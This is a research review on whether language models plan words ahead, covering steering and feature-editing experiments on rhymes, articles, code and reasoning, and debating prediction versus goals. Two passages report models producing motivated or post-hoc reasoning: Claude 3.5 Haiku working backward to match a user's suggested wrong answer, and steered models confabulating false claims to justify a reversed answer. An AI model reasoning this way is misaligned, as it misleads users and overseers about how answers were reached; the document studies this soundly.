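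In another test, the models continued unrelated children's stories with the noun features boosted. They often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence that the noun's features don't promote the article directly. A story can also put "the" or "her" before "accountant", so these features probably influence the choice between "a" and "an" only where the sentence already calls for one of them.

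The second explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single two-word unit. Writing "an" would then begin the answer, just as "New" begins "New York", and would require no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also choose the right verb in sentences like "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there is 1 cat", and that "is 1 cat" is unlikely to be a stored phrase.

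On 360 problems like this, the 8B and 14B models always chose "is" when one animal was left. Zeroing the features for the coming number made "is" less likely, and boosting those features made "is" more likely in models that had chosen the wrong verb. The smaller models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb, so they wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

This is a good answer to the stored-phrase objection, but the "1" features might influence the verb because they represent how many cats there are, rather than a plan to write "1". A writer would choose "there is" because one cat remains, whether or not the next word was going to be "1". The "accountant" test is stronger in this respect because "an" depends on the sound of the next word, and "bookkeeper", which also describes someone who handles financial records, would need "a".

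The effect didn't carry over well to Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender ("el pulpo", the octopus). No model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and the edits changed little. The researchers found few features for the upcoming noun, and those they did find responded to the English word, which has no gender.

They had more success in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, a bit like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". This time they swapped the target noun in ten sentences that each need a different measure word, suppressing the features for one sentence's noun and boosting those for another's. The share of cases in which the model wrote the other sentence's measure word generally rose with model size, from 20% to 52%.

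In the Chinese test, the new intermediate word fits the new target, so the test is an example of replanning on the smallest possible scale. However, the edit still had about half its effect with other features frozen, which weakens the evidence. This may be because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. For example, the measure word for cocktails means "cup", and a feature for cocktails could promote "cup" directly, just as it might promote "glass" or "bar".

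### Changing the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues swapped answers in all 23 models they had steered towards new rhymes. They paired nouns that need different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale" or "eye" and "heart". Some questions pointed to one noun, while others, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", suited both. Each prompt began with two worked examples, answered "a bicycle" and "an airplane", so that the model would include an article.

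As with rhymes, they computed a steering vector from the average difference between questions about the two nouns. They added it at one token near the end of the question, trying the last word, the question mark and the line break after it. The last word usually worked best, but the question mark was best for the Llama and Qwen models on the questions that suited both nouns, and for one Qwen3 model on the more pointed questions.

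Steering changed the article in the expected direction in every model. For example, with "whale" as the target, answers contained "a" more often and "an" less often. The noun was harder to change. When a question clearly pointed to one noun, steering toward the other noun produced it far less often than a question about it did. Steering worked better on questions that suited both nouns.

The researchers counted articles and nouns separately, so an answer of "a hippo" would count as a success for the article even though the edit failed to produce "whale". The results show that the edit influences both words, but not how often it changed both in the same answer.

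It is also unclear whether the edit changed an answer the model had already represented. The vector comes from questions about whales and questions about elephants, so it encodes the questions' topics as well as their answers. Adding it at the last word might make the model process a question about trunks as if it were about oceans, and "a whale" would then be the ordinary answer to that different question. Edits to a rhyme cue have the same problem. It affects Hanna and Ameisen's test much less, because they edited features for the noun itself.

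The edit seems to work through a different mechanism from the rhyme edits. In Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads that carry the rhyme into the second line contribute little to question answering, where another head, in layer 39, seems particularly important. So the model doesn't rely on one general mechanism for whatever planning it does.

Maar and colleagues also ran a small test with a longer gap between the edit and the target. They asked Gemma 3 27B questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and supplied "Now there" as the start of its answer. They edited the question mark, several tokens before the model wrote the verb and the number.

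| Answer without the edit | Target of the edit | Verb changed to match the target | Number changed to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| is 1 | are 3 | 52.8% | 0% |
| are 3 | is 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |

When the target was 3, the verb changed in over half of the answers but the number never became 3. The edit seems to have made the sentence plural without changing the answer, which is the opposite of what a planned target should do. When the target was 1, both changes were rare on average, but on the question about the keys, the model wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. Each answer had only ten test questions, so this one may account for most of the average.

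To check whether the model wrote "1" only because it had already written "is", the researchers added "is" to the prompt instead of making the edit. The model never answered "1", so in the successful cases the edit must have influenced the number in some way other than through the verb. This control wouldn't work in every model, because Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 14B and 32B tend to write "1" after a wrong "is".

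### Preparing for a word in a story

A model can choose the words that lead to a target more freely in ordinary prose than in poetry, but the Qwen3 models rarely prepared for an edited target. Hanna and Ameisen used 100 openings of children's stories, each 5 to 15 tokens long, and boosted features for words like "night" to three, five or seven times their original strength. At most 10% of the 14B model's continuations contained the target word, made sense and prepared for it.

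One story normally continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it". Boosting the "night" feature changed this to "She saw a cat in the night". Boosting "dream" gave phrases like "American dream".

Claude judged whether the text made sense, and agreed with the researchers on 80% of a sample of 100. The researchers judged the wording themselves. The larger models adapted their wording more often. In many failures, the target word never appeared or the edit ruined the sentence, as in "there was a day when all the day of day day day".

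The successes are also modest. "In the night" and "American dream" are common phrases, and the researchers suggest that the features may promote familiar word sequences ending in the target. This makes the stored-phrase objection more convincing here than for "an accountant". None of these examples shows preparation beginning several words before the target, as it did when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote of pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit".

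### Removing a target from code

An edit's effect on code is easy to assess because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B could solve and looked for features promoting a token that the model would write later. By their criteria, the model planned in 13 tasks and improvised in 11. They left the rest unclassified as ambiguous, because either the target already appeared in the prompt or the edit turned the output into nonsense.

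In one task, the model had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. It normally begins by sorting the list with `digits.sort()`. Features promoting "sort" were active before it wrote "digits". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model began with `max_num =` instead and never sorted the list, and the program failed its tests.

Two of their other examples are less convincing because the features they suppressed were in the model's first layer. One of these features was active at the word "find" in the task description and supposedly represented a "2" in a formula much later in the program. As with the early-layer patches in poems, suppressing it might simply have interfered with how the model processed that word.

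These experiments mostly show that the original code depended on the target, because the researchers removed the target without supplying a new one. The exception is a task on tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The base version of Gemma 2 2B wrote a wrong formula, 1 + 2(*n* − 1), and had active features for both the minus sign in that formula and the "2" in the correct one. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula, *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6.

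This result resembles the edit that changed Haiku's "starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". Both models had two candidates active, and suppressing one led to text that suited the other. Of the code experiments, this one comes closest to replanning, but it covers only one task.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a navigation experiment that used new goals but can't show whether the model changed its route. As OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B moved through a grid, the researchers replaced some of its activations with ones from runs in which they had moved either the goal or the agent. Replacing activations in a single layer never changed the next move in 456 attempts, while replacing them in every layer always did. But replacing every layer at the token that produces the move would guarantee the other run's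 move, however the model represents its goal. The researchers also checked only the next move, not whether later moves led to the new goal.

### Working back from a suggested answer

One striking example of backward planning outside poetry is an arithmetic problem. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5. Haiku can't work out this cosine directly, but the prompt said the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, the value that produces 4 when multiplied by 5.

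According to the attribution graph, Haiku found 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by the number it was about to multiply by. The researchers tested this by suppressing features inside the model. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8. Suppressing the later features for the result of the division made a response beginning with "8" less likely.

These edits only removed parts of the calculation. The researchers gave Haiku a different target by changing the suggested answer in the prompt, and its reasoning then consistently ended at the new suggestion. They also varied the suggestion in a problem that Haiku can solve, based on the square root of 0.64, and it always reached the correct answer despite some second-guessing.

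This is better evidence of working backwards than the "an accountant" example. No common phrase or association connects 4 with 0.8, and the right intermediate value depends on a step that Haiku hasn't written yet. If the next step were to multiply by 8, the intermediate value would have to be 0.5.

The new target came from the prompt, not from an internal edit, so this isn't replanning. A suitable test would leave "4" in the prompt, replace Haiku's features for "4" with those for "3", and check whether Haiku wrote 0.6 and then finished with 3.

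### Changing an answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, edited a model's internal representation of its answer and then read the reasoning that followed. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

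They first averaged the activations from just before the reasoning began, separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no". The difference between the two averages predicted the final answer well on three of the four tasks, but less well on logical deduction, where the models more often needed the reasoning to find the answer.

The researchers then used this difference as a steering vector on questions that the models had answered correctly. Steering often reversed the answer, and always did so more often than a random vector of the same length. They used another model, GPT-5-mini, to classify the reasoning in the reversed cases:

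- **Confabulation:** the model states something false that supports the new answer. In one example, it wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about him was plausible.
- **Non-entailment:** the model states true premises, then gives the new answer even though it doesn't follow from them.
- **Hallucination:** some of the premises are false and the answer doesn't follow from them either.

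Confabulation corresponds to replanning, and non-entailment corresponds to forward planning alone. Hallucination resembles an edit that disrupts the text, and it became more common as the researchers increased the steering strength.

In the Messi example, the model writes a whole false claim from which the new answer follows, a much larger change than a different article. However, Cox and colleagues applied the vector at every token the model generated, including the answer. The false claim may therefore come from the edit acting while the model writes it, rather than from an answer the model represented before it started reasoning. They suggest stopping the edit before the final answer to test whether the altered reasoning is enough to reverse that answer. Testing for an earlier plan would also require editing only the token before the reasoning.

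They also doubt that the vector represents a specific answer, because the words it promotes are mostly general concepts like "impossible". The edit might instead make the model treat the sentence about Messi as plausible, which could lead it to claim that he plays basketball without having planned any particular answer.

In the one reasoning model they tried, which developers had trained with reinforcement learning to deliberate before answering, steering rarely changed the answer.

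## Could an edited prediction produce the same rewriting as an edited goal?

In the published poems, it could. After Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". Two explanations fit that change equally well:

- **Inferential ripple:** the model predicts text. The edit changes how it expects the line to end, and the earlier words change because different words tend to come before that ending.
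- **Instrumental replanning:** the model selects words for their effects. The edit changes the ending it is trying to reach, and the earlier words change because they help bring the new ending about.

Both count as replanning, but they disagree about why the model writes the new words.

### Working backwards with Bayes' rule

If you know how a line ends, you can make a better guess at the words before it. Bayes' rule tells you how to adjust the guess. The probability of getting both a certain next word and a certain ending is *P*(ending) × *P*(word | ending), but it is also *P*(word) × *P*(ending | word). Setting these equal and dividing by *P*(ending) gives *P*(word | ending). Since *P*(ending) is the same for every candidate word, we can leave it out when comparing candidates:

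*P*(word | text so far, ending) ∝ *P*(word | text so far) × *P*(ending | text so far, word)

The first factor is how likely the word is regardless of the ending. The second is how likely the line is to reach the ending once it contains that word.

Here is an example with invented numbers. After "His hunger was", suppose that a model gives "like" and "a" a probability of 0.5 each.

| | "like" | "a" |
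|---|---|---|
| Probability as the next word | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the line then ends in "rabbit" | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the line then ends in "habit" | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Probability as the next word if the line will end in "rabbit" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability as the next word if the line will end in "habit" | 0.125 | 0.875 |

For "rabbit", the products are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for "like" and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for "a", so "like" gets a probability of 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8. For "habit", the products are 0.025 and 0.175, so "like" gets 0.025 / 0.2 = 0.125. A model whose prediction changes from "rabbit" to "habit" will therefore switch from "like" to "a", although nothing in the calculation represents a goal.

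The edit to Haiku only made "rabbit" less likely and didn't make "habit" certain, but the same reasoning applies. A model that is unsure of the ending averages over the possibilities:

*P*(word | text so far) = Σ *P*(ending | text so far) × *P*(word | text so far, ending)

In the example, "rabbit" has a total probability of 0.25. If an edit removes it and the other endings keep their relative probabilities, "like" falls from 0.5 to (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.4, and "a" becomes the most likely word.

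A model that only predicts text would also change its next word if an edit changed the weight it gave to each ending. So the effect of the edits doesn't support the claim by Lindsey and colleagues that Haiku does more than predict its own output.

A real model needn't do this calculation. It could have learned that lines ending in an animal's name often contain a comparison. Its training text would contain such patterns, partly because human poets often choose a rhyme first and then write towards it.

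### A writer who wanted the ending would pick the same words

Now suppose the model has a certain ending as its goal and picks the word that makes that ending most likely. For "rabbit" it picks "like", because 0.4 is higher than 0.1. For "habit" it picks "a", because 0.35 is higher than 0.05. The predicting model favours the same words.

An edited prediction and an edited goal can produce different rewriting when one word is much more natural than the other. If "like" started with a probability of 0.1 and "a" with 0.9, a model expecting "rabbit" would give "like" a probability of only about 0.31, while a model that chose words only to reach "rabbit" would still pick "like". But a goal-directed model would presumably also favor words that sound natural. It might then balance naturalness against reaching "rabbit" just as Bayes' rule does, and we don't know in advance how much weight it would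 give to each.

A general reason for this overlap is that planners can use the same calculation as predictors. *Planning as inference* (Botvinick and Toussaint, 2012) describes a way of planning that AI researchers had been developing since the 1980s. The planner has a model of how actions lead to outcomes and rewards. It assumes that it will get the reward and infers which actions make that assumption most plausible, instead of searching forward through possible actions. Engineers have used the method in robotics, for example to find a posture in which a robot can grasp a partly hidden object.

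Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, works out when the two agree. The derivation adds a variable *O* at each step, which is 1 if the step is "optimal", and ties it to the reward:

*P*(*O* = 1 | state, action) = exp(reward)

Assuming that every step is optimal then gives:

*P*(sequence | all steps optimal) ∝ *P*(sequence) × exp(total reward)

For a couplet, let the actions be words and let *P*(sequence) be the probability that the model would normally write a given line. The reward is 0 if the line ends in "rabbit" and minus infinity if it doesn't, so the exponential is 1 for "rabbit" lines and 0 for all others. The result is the model's normal mix of lines, restricted to those that end in "rabbit". A model that predicted the "rabbit" ending without having it as a goal would write the same mix.

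Both calculations depend on *P*(ending | text so far, word). For the predictor, this probability measures how well a word fits the expected ending. In Levine's derivation, its logarithm is the value of choosing that word.

This derivation yields a planner that maximises reward plus entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, so it doesn't always take the single best action. In the couplet, it would always reach "rabbit" but otherwise stay as close as possible to the model's normal writing.

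Levine finds an exact match between planning and inference only when every action has one definite result. Writing a couplet meets this condition, because after the model picks "like", the new text is always the old text plus "like". The two explanations can therefore agree perfectly in the poetry experiments.

Expecting a good outcome and choosing well lead to the same couplet, but they can lead to different choices when chance affects the result. Suppose that one action is guaranteed a value of −10, while another has a 1% chance of 0 and a 99% chance of −20. The gamble is worth −19.8 on average, so a sensible planner would avoid it. But plain inference from the assumption of success scores the gamble at log(0.01 × *e*⁰ + 0.99 × *e*⁻²⁰), or about −4.6, and so ranks it higher. In effect, this treats luck as something the planner can influence. Levine corrects the problem by keeping the odds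 of chance events fixed during inference.

### Are goals just a kind of prediction?

Some neuroscientists come close to denying that predictions and goals differ. *Hierarchical Active Inference* sets out a theory of the brain, called active inference, in which an outcome's value corresponds to its prior probability. In this theory, goals are outcomes that the organism strongly expects, and it acts in ways that bring them about.

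*From pixels to planning* describes an artificial agent that controls a paddle. The agent predicts that the next event will be on a path to a reward, and the paddle's movements fulfil the prediction. The agent has no explicit representation of its own actions. If it has goals, a language model that only predicts a line ending in "rabbit" might have a goal too.

But active inference still has to separate two sources of expectation. The paddle agent expects rewards because its designers gave it that expectation, and its predictions would be poor if it couldn't move the paddle. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* makes a related distinction between perception, which starts from observations the agent has already made, and choosing an action, which starts from outcomes it desires in the future. Active inference describes both with the same mathematics, but desired outcomes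 are still different from observed ones.

Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) imagines a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists include bread but the man has bought rice. The man's list is correct and he has bought the wrong thing, whereas the detective has made a mistake in his list and should cross out bread. A belief is like the detective's list, which is supposed to fit the world, while a desire or an intention is like the shopping list, which the world is supposed to fit.

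This is hard to apply to a language model because the model writes the text it predicts. Imagine the detective writes a forecast before the man reaches the shop, and the man picks it up by mistake and shops from it. His basket will match the list, so if someone first changes "bread" to "rice", he will buy rice. We couldn't tell from the basket that the list began as a forecast. Similarly, when researchers change a planned word and Haiku's line changes to match, we can't tell from the line alone whether the word was a forecast or an instruction.

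Anscombe counts expressions of intention as predictions too, but distinguishes them from estimates of the future because a person would justify an intention with a reason for acting and an estimate with evidence. In the carrot couplet, the first line ends in "grab it", which is evidence that a poet's next line might end in "rabbit" and also a reason to end it that way. So tracing where the planned word came from doesn't show whether it is an intention or an estimate here, because the path in the attribution graph from the rhyme to "rabbit" fits both explanations.

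The philosopher Michael Smith tried to state direction of fit more precisely by describing what happens when the world doesn't match a belief or desire. On his account, a belief tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is false, while a desire tends to persist and disposes the person to bring about what they want. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, object that some beliefs persist and some desires don't. In their examples, Fred sees enormous storm clouds and still believes that it won't rain, while Sue stops wanting the 49ers to win once they start losing.

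They also argue that the definition is circular, because a perception removes a belief only if the person takes it as evidence against that belief, and taking something as evidence already involves believing something. This is a good objection to defining belief and desire by direction of fit. It doesn't show that belief and desire are the same, and Sobel and Copp agree that different standards apply to them. But a planned word that persists in unsuitable text might therefore be a prediction that the model failed to revise, rather than a goal.

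### When only a fact has changed

In the Texas experiment, swapping Texas for California changed Haiku's answer about Dallas from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This is a clear case of inferential ripple, because Haiku computes the capital partly from the state.

Writing "Sacramento" can't put Dallas in California, but writing "like a starving" can help produce a line that ends in "rabbit". An edited goal could therefore explain the change in the poem but not the change in the capital, while an edited prediction could explain both. "Sacramento" comes after the edited step and "like" comes before the rhyme, but this difference doesn't matter because inference works in both directions.

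The term "ripple" comes from research on knowledge editing, where researchers usually change a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer on every prompt. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran et al., 2023) defines ripple effects as the other facts that must change because of an edit. For example, if an edit changes Rome's location from Italy to France, the Colosseum's location must change to France too.

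Their benchmark contains about 5,000 edits, with questions about facts that should change and facts that shouldn't. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should also name that person as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same. The three editing methods they tested could change the chosen fact but often failed to change the facts that followed from it.

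More recent results are also mixed. *SUIT* (2025) compares three methods on 100 edits from this benchmark. Two of them got about half of the questions right when the answer depended on a further fact about the new object, such as the new sibling's profession. All three scored zero when the question identified the subject indirectly, for example as "the founder of Paisley Park Records". *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests five methods on GPT-J, an older open model with six billion parameters. On average, about 63% of the facts that should have changed did change, but about 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same also changed.

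Models' failure to follow the consequences of a changed fact is weak evidence that a well-rewritten line must involve more than inference from a changed prediction. Knowledge editing changes how a model stores a fact, and a differently worded question may never use the changed part. An edit at the line break instead changes an activation that the model can use directly as it writes the next line.

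Cohen and colleagues also found that putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the parameter edits they tested. This suggests that models follow a change more reliably when it is part of what they are currently processing. The rewritten lines aren't always coherent, as "his hunger was like a ferocious mouse" shows. Both imperfect planning and changed predictions that the model follows imperfectly would produce some good lines and some bad ones.

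### Nothing marks the word as a goal

The text fits both explanations, so the model's internal representations might be more informative. Separate features in Haiku for "rabbit" as a topic and "rabbit" as a word to aim for would be evidence for instrumental replanning, but researchers haven't found such a distinction. The planned-word features that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen3 are ordinary features for those words, and so is Haiku's "green" feature.

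Failing to find a feature that marks goals is only weak evidence that the edits just change a prediction. The transcoder may have missed such a feature, or the model may mark goals through a combination of features or through attention patterns, which attribution graphs treat as fixed.

A better reply is that a goal doesn't need a special mark. In *Desire*, Pettit (1998) discusses an account on which a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, with or without a particular feeling. For example, one person wants coffee and another believes there is coffee in the cup. Both are thinking about coffee, but only the first person's thought is a desire, because of its role in what that person does.

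Lindsey and colleagues found that the same features in Haiku can represent an answer to write down or an intermediate result, depending on the context. When Haiku completes `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, its features for "4 + 5" push it towards writing "9", as they would if the sum were the whole problem. But because a multiplication follows, they also pass 9 on to the next step, and the model answers 27. Position matters too, since the "green" edit affected the couplet's ending only at the line break. A feature for an ordinary word could therefore represent a goal in one place and not in another.

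This reply shows that a planned word could be a goal, but not that it is one. Researchers have found that the planned word "rabbit" promotes "rabbit" at the end of the line and suitable words before it. A prediction of the ending would do the same. Instrumental replanning also requires the model to pick the earlier words because they help it reach the ending, not just because they usually appear in lines that end that way. Changing the planned word and reading the new line isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities, but other tests could.

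Inferential ripple is the simpler explanation for models trained only to predict text, because predicting well already requires them to adjust earlier words to a likely ending. The base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B are trained this way, and they also change their rhymes after an edit at the line break. The argument is weaker for Claude, because Anthropic trains it further after pretraining, which could teach it to choose words for their consequences.

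## Which tests would show instrumental replanning, and how do the reported cases fare?

Researchers can tell an edited goal from an edited prediction only in situations where the two would lead a model to write different words. The table lists five tests that could create such situations. Nobody seems to have run any of them in full on a planned word, so most of the results come from experiments done for other purposes.

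| Test | If the edit changed a prediction | If the edit changed a goal | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Persistence:** forced words block the usual route | The model comes to doubt the target | The model finds another route | One couplet, inconclusive |
| **Sensitivity to means:** the context changes which words lead to the target | The words change to suit | The words change to suit | Partial pass, but both explanations predict it |
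| **Unfamiliar targets:** no stock phrase leads to the target | The model struggles if it relies on learned phrases | The model builds a new route | A few good lines in Claude, mostly failures in Qwen3 |
| **Higher aim:** the target breaks the rhyme | The model writes towards it anyway | The model rejects it | Two Claude models wrote towards it, but the edits may have been too strong |
| **Separation from belief:** the model reports a line instead of composing one | The report changes too | Only composed lines change | Not tried |

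These are typical predictions, and a very good predictor would behave like a goal-directed writer on several of the tests.

### Does the target survive an obstacle?

Suppose researchers inject "green" at the line break and then force the model to continue with "His hunger was like a starving". If "green" is a goal, the model should look for wording that still ends the line in "green" despite these words. If "green" is a prediction, the model should become less confident that the line will end that way, as a reader with the same expectation would.

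The amount a prediction should fall depends on how probable the edit made it. Suppose the edit raises the probability of "green" to 80%, and the forced words are 20 times as likely in lines with other endings. The odds then go from 4 to 1 in favour of "green" to 5 to 1 against, a probability of about 17%. But if the edit raises "green" to 99.9%, the same words only reduce it to about 98%, which makes the prediction hard to distinguish from a goal. A good test would therefore first measure how probable the edit makes the target, then check whether the target survives more often than that probability can explain.

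In the closest published case, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced "green" less often when "like a starving" was already written than when it wrote the whole line, and it sometimes added a word to make "green" fit. This result is consistent with either explanation, and Lindsey and colleagues tried the edit with only one set of fixed words.

The edited Qwen3 models reached the new rhyme about as often when Hanna and Ameisen made them keep their old words as when the models could change them. This may not show persistence, because these models mostly retrieve the rhyme near the end of the line, and the old words may not have interfered with any plan.

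Persistence is also less impressive because nothing the model writes later can overwrite the edited activation at the line break. The test can only show whether the model keeps using that activation.

Plans may also change without an edit or an obstacle. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked two open models to guess the heights of random British adults, 60 guesses in a row, from 69 different starting heights. They used the model's activations at each comma to predict the third guess after it. The predictions improved as the list grew, eventually explaining nearly 80% of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen-2.5-7B's.

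Yan and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. A human-written prompt differs slightly from the model's own language, so the model's predictions about how to continue are uncertain, and its first plan is based on a general prior. As the model generates more text, its predictions become more certain, and the plan shifts and then settles.

In a second experiment, the researchers showed the models 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and asked for more. When the curve's mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, but its later numbers moved close to 10. When the 64 numbers were ones Llama had generated itself, its first number averaged 9.4.

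Yan and colleagues didn't edit the models' plans, and they say they don't know whether free text follows the same pattern. The first result might also be due to repetition. The models always picked their most likely token, and if they fell into a repeating pattern, later guesses would be easier to predict without any firmer plan. Still, the study is a good reason to compare edited targets with unedited ones in a persistence test, since an unedited plan may not last either.

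Llama's numbers came closer to what the prompt specified. This could be a prediction improving with more text or a model adjusting its plan to reach a goal, so a shifting plan doesn't favour either explanation.

### Do the intermediate words follow the context?

For this test, researchers would keep the target word the same and change which words lead to it. They might inject "green" as the target after a first line about a meadow, then after one about an inexperienced sailor. "Verdant" would lead to "green" in the meadow poem, and "young and" would lead to it in the sailor poem.

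Both explanations predict that the words will follow the context, because both depend on how likely each word makes the ending. A result where the words didn't follow the context would be more informative, since it would suggest that the edit triggers the same lead-in everywhere.

Haiku partly passes this test. It led up to "green" by mentioning a meadow in one poem and the carrot's youth in another, but it often only joined "green" to another adjective with "and", which works almost anywhere. Maar and colleagues added each steering vector to 20 different first lines, and the second lines led to the new rhyme more often than chance. It would be hard to get this result with a single lead-in, but a small set of them might be enough.

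The cosine problem, in which Haiku worked back from a suggested answer, would allow a more exact test. Researchers could keep the suggested answer, change the multiplier and check whether Haiku's value for the cosine changes to match. Lindsey and colleagues varied the suggested answer instead, which changes the target rather than the means of reaching it.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need words that often accompany an outcome without causing it. For example, in transcripts of a card game, players with good cards might tend to say they feel lucky. If an edit makes a model expect to win, a pure predictor should say this more often because winners do, while a model that is trying to win has no reason to say it. Both should prefer strong moves, so only the remark would distinguish them.

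### Can the model reach an unfamiliar target?

A model that has only learned common phrases can end a line in "night" by writing "in the night". It should have more trouble ending a line in an invented word that the prompt defines, such as a name for a lamp that burns underwater. A model that has the word as its goal might use the definition to lead up to it, perhaps by mentioning waves and then a glow. A good predictor could do the same if it had learned how meanings generally fit together, so passing this test would rule out stock phrases as the explanation, but not prediction.

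When Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen3 models towards ordinary words in stories, they mostly got stock phrases. They conclude that these models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common and important cases, and don't have one mechanism for every planning task. If so, Qwen3 should do badly with an invented word.

Haiku's line about books whose pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit" is the best evidence of a new route to the edited target, because Haiku must have combined the poem's subject with information about rabbits. But "hop" and "bounce" are typical of rabbits, and a general bias toward rabbit-related words could have produced them.

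Nobody appears to have tried an invented word as the planned target. A transcoder is unlikely to have a feature for such a word, but researchers could run the model on a poem that uses it, save an activation from just before the word, and patch that activation into the model's run on another poem.

### Does the model reject a word that breaks the rhyme?

"Rabbit" is a useful ending for the carrot couplet because it rhymes with "grab it". The edit replaces this planned word with "green", which doesn't rhyme. If Haiku treats its planned word as a means to a rhyming couplet, it should reject "green" and look for a word that rhymes. If the edit changed only the ending that Haiku expects, Haiku should write towards "green".

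Haiku usually wrote towards the injected word, both in the carrot couplet and in the other 25 poems, even though doing so broke the rhyme. The "mouse" edit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a similar effect in Claude Opus 4.6, though less reliably.

The edited carrot lines that missed "green" don't show a return to the rhyme either, since the only other endings listed are "sheen" and "red". Some of the 22% of lines whose endings aren't listed could rhyme, and so could some of the failures in the other poems, but Lindsey and colleagues print only successes from those poems.

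When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" without injecting another word, Haiku still mostly kept the rhyme, with 70% of lines ending in "it" or "habit". So Haiku seems to use the rhyme to find candidate words, but not to check an injected one.

The attribution graph suggests why. The "green" edit comes after the step in which the rhyme activates candidate words. The model could still compare "green" with "grab it" at later tokens, but either it doesn't or the comparison has too little effect to change the ending.

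This is evidence against the strongest form of instrumental replanning, in which the model picks an ending to make the rhyme and then picks other words to lead to that ending. It doesn't count against a simpler form in which "green" is a goal in itself, since someone told only to end on "green" would also ignore the rhyme.

The broken rhymes don't fit a changed prediction perfectly either. The prompt contains the phrase "A rhyming couplet", so a good predictor should assign a low probability to a line ending in "green" after one ending in "grab it". On either explanation, the edit must have outweighed the rhyme.

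A serious objection is that a strong artificial edit may override a correction the model would normally make. In the carrot couplet, the researchers pushed "rabbit" and "habit" far below their normal activity while injecting "green". Haiku might usually drop a bad candidate because a rhyming one is more active, but the edit had suppressed the two obvious rhymes.

The other 25 poems are partial evidence against this objection. For these poems, Lindsey and colleagues describe only injecting a word, which would have left Haiku's own candidates in place, and Haiku still ended the line with the injected word most of the time. But the injection may have been much stronger than any candidate Haiku would produce itself.

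A weaker edit would be a fairer test. Researchers could inject "green" and an unusual rhyming word, such as "inhabit", each at increasing strengths. If the rhyme matters to the plan, "green" should need a stronger edit than "inhabit", and the difference should shrink in prompts for unrhymed verse. The swap that changed "fight" to "light" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 would suit this experiment because it only exchanges amounts already present in the activation. But a predictor that has learned that couplets rhyme would also need a stronger edit for "green", so this result would show only that the rhyme still constrains the planned word.

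Most edits in open models can't help test for instrumental replanning, because Ma and Rui, like Maar and colleagues, changed the rhyme sound itself. A second line that matches the new sound doesn't rhyme with the first line as written, but it may still rhyme with the first line as the model represents it.

### Would the same edit change a report?

This test would separate a model's beliefs about a line from its goal in writing one. Researchers would pick a couplet that the model has memorized and put only the first line in the prompt. They would ask for the original second line in one condition and a new second line in the other, and make the same edit at the line break in both.

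If the edit changes a belief about how the line ends, the model should misquote the original line. If it changes a goal, the model should write a different line but still quote the original correctly.

If the model recalls the couplet without using the line break, the edit would leave the quotation unchanged under both explanations, so the test couldn't distinguish them. Researchers would first need to find an edit at the line break that does change what the model recalls. Asking the model how its own line will end wouldn't work instead, because a writer who intends to finish on "green" also expects to.

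The "mouse" edit may have been an accidental version of this test, because Opus 4.6 may have been reciting the published couplet rather than composing one. If it was reciting, the edit changed what it recalled, which would suggest a changed belief. Otherwise, the result is not evidence about reports.

### Networks that plan routes

Some networks that play simple games do better on these tests, because walls can block their plans.

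*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that earlier researchers had trained to reach cheese in a maze. At a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels track where the cheese is. Setting just one of that layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze, though less reliably than moving the cheese itself.

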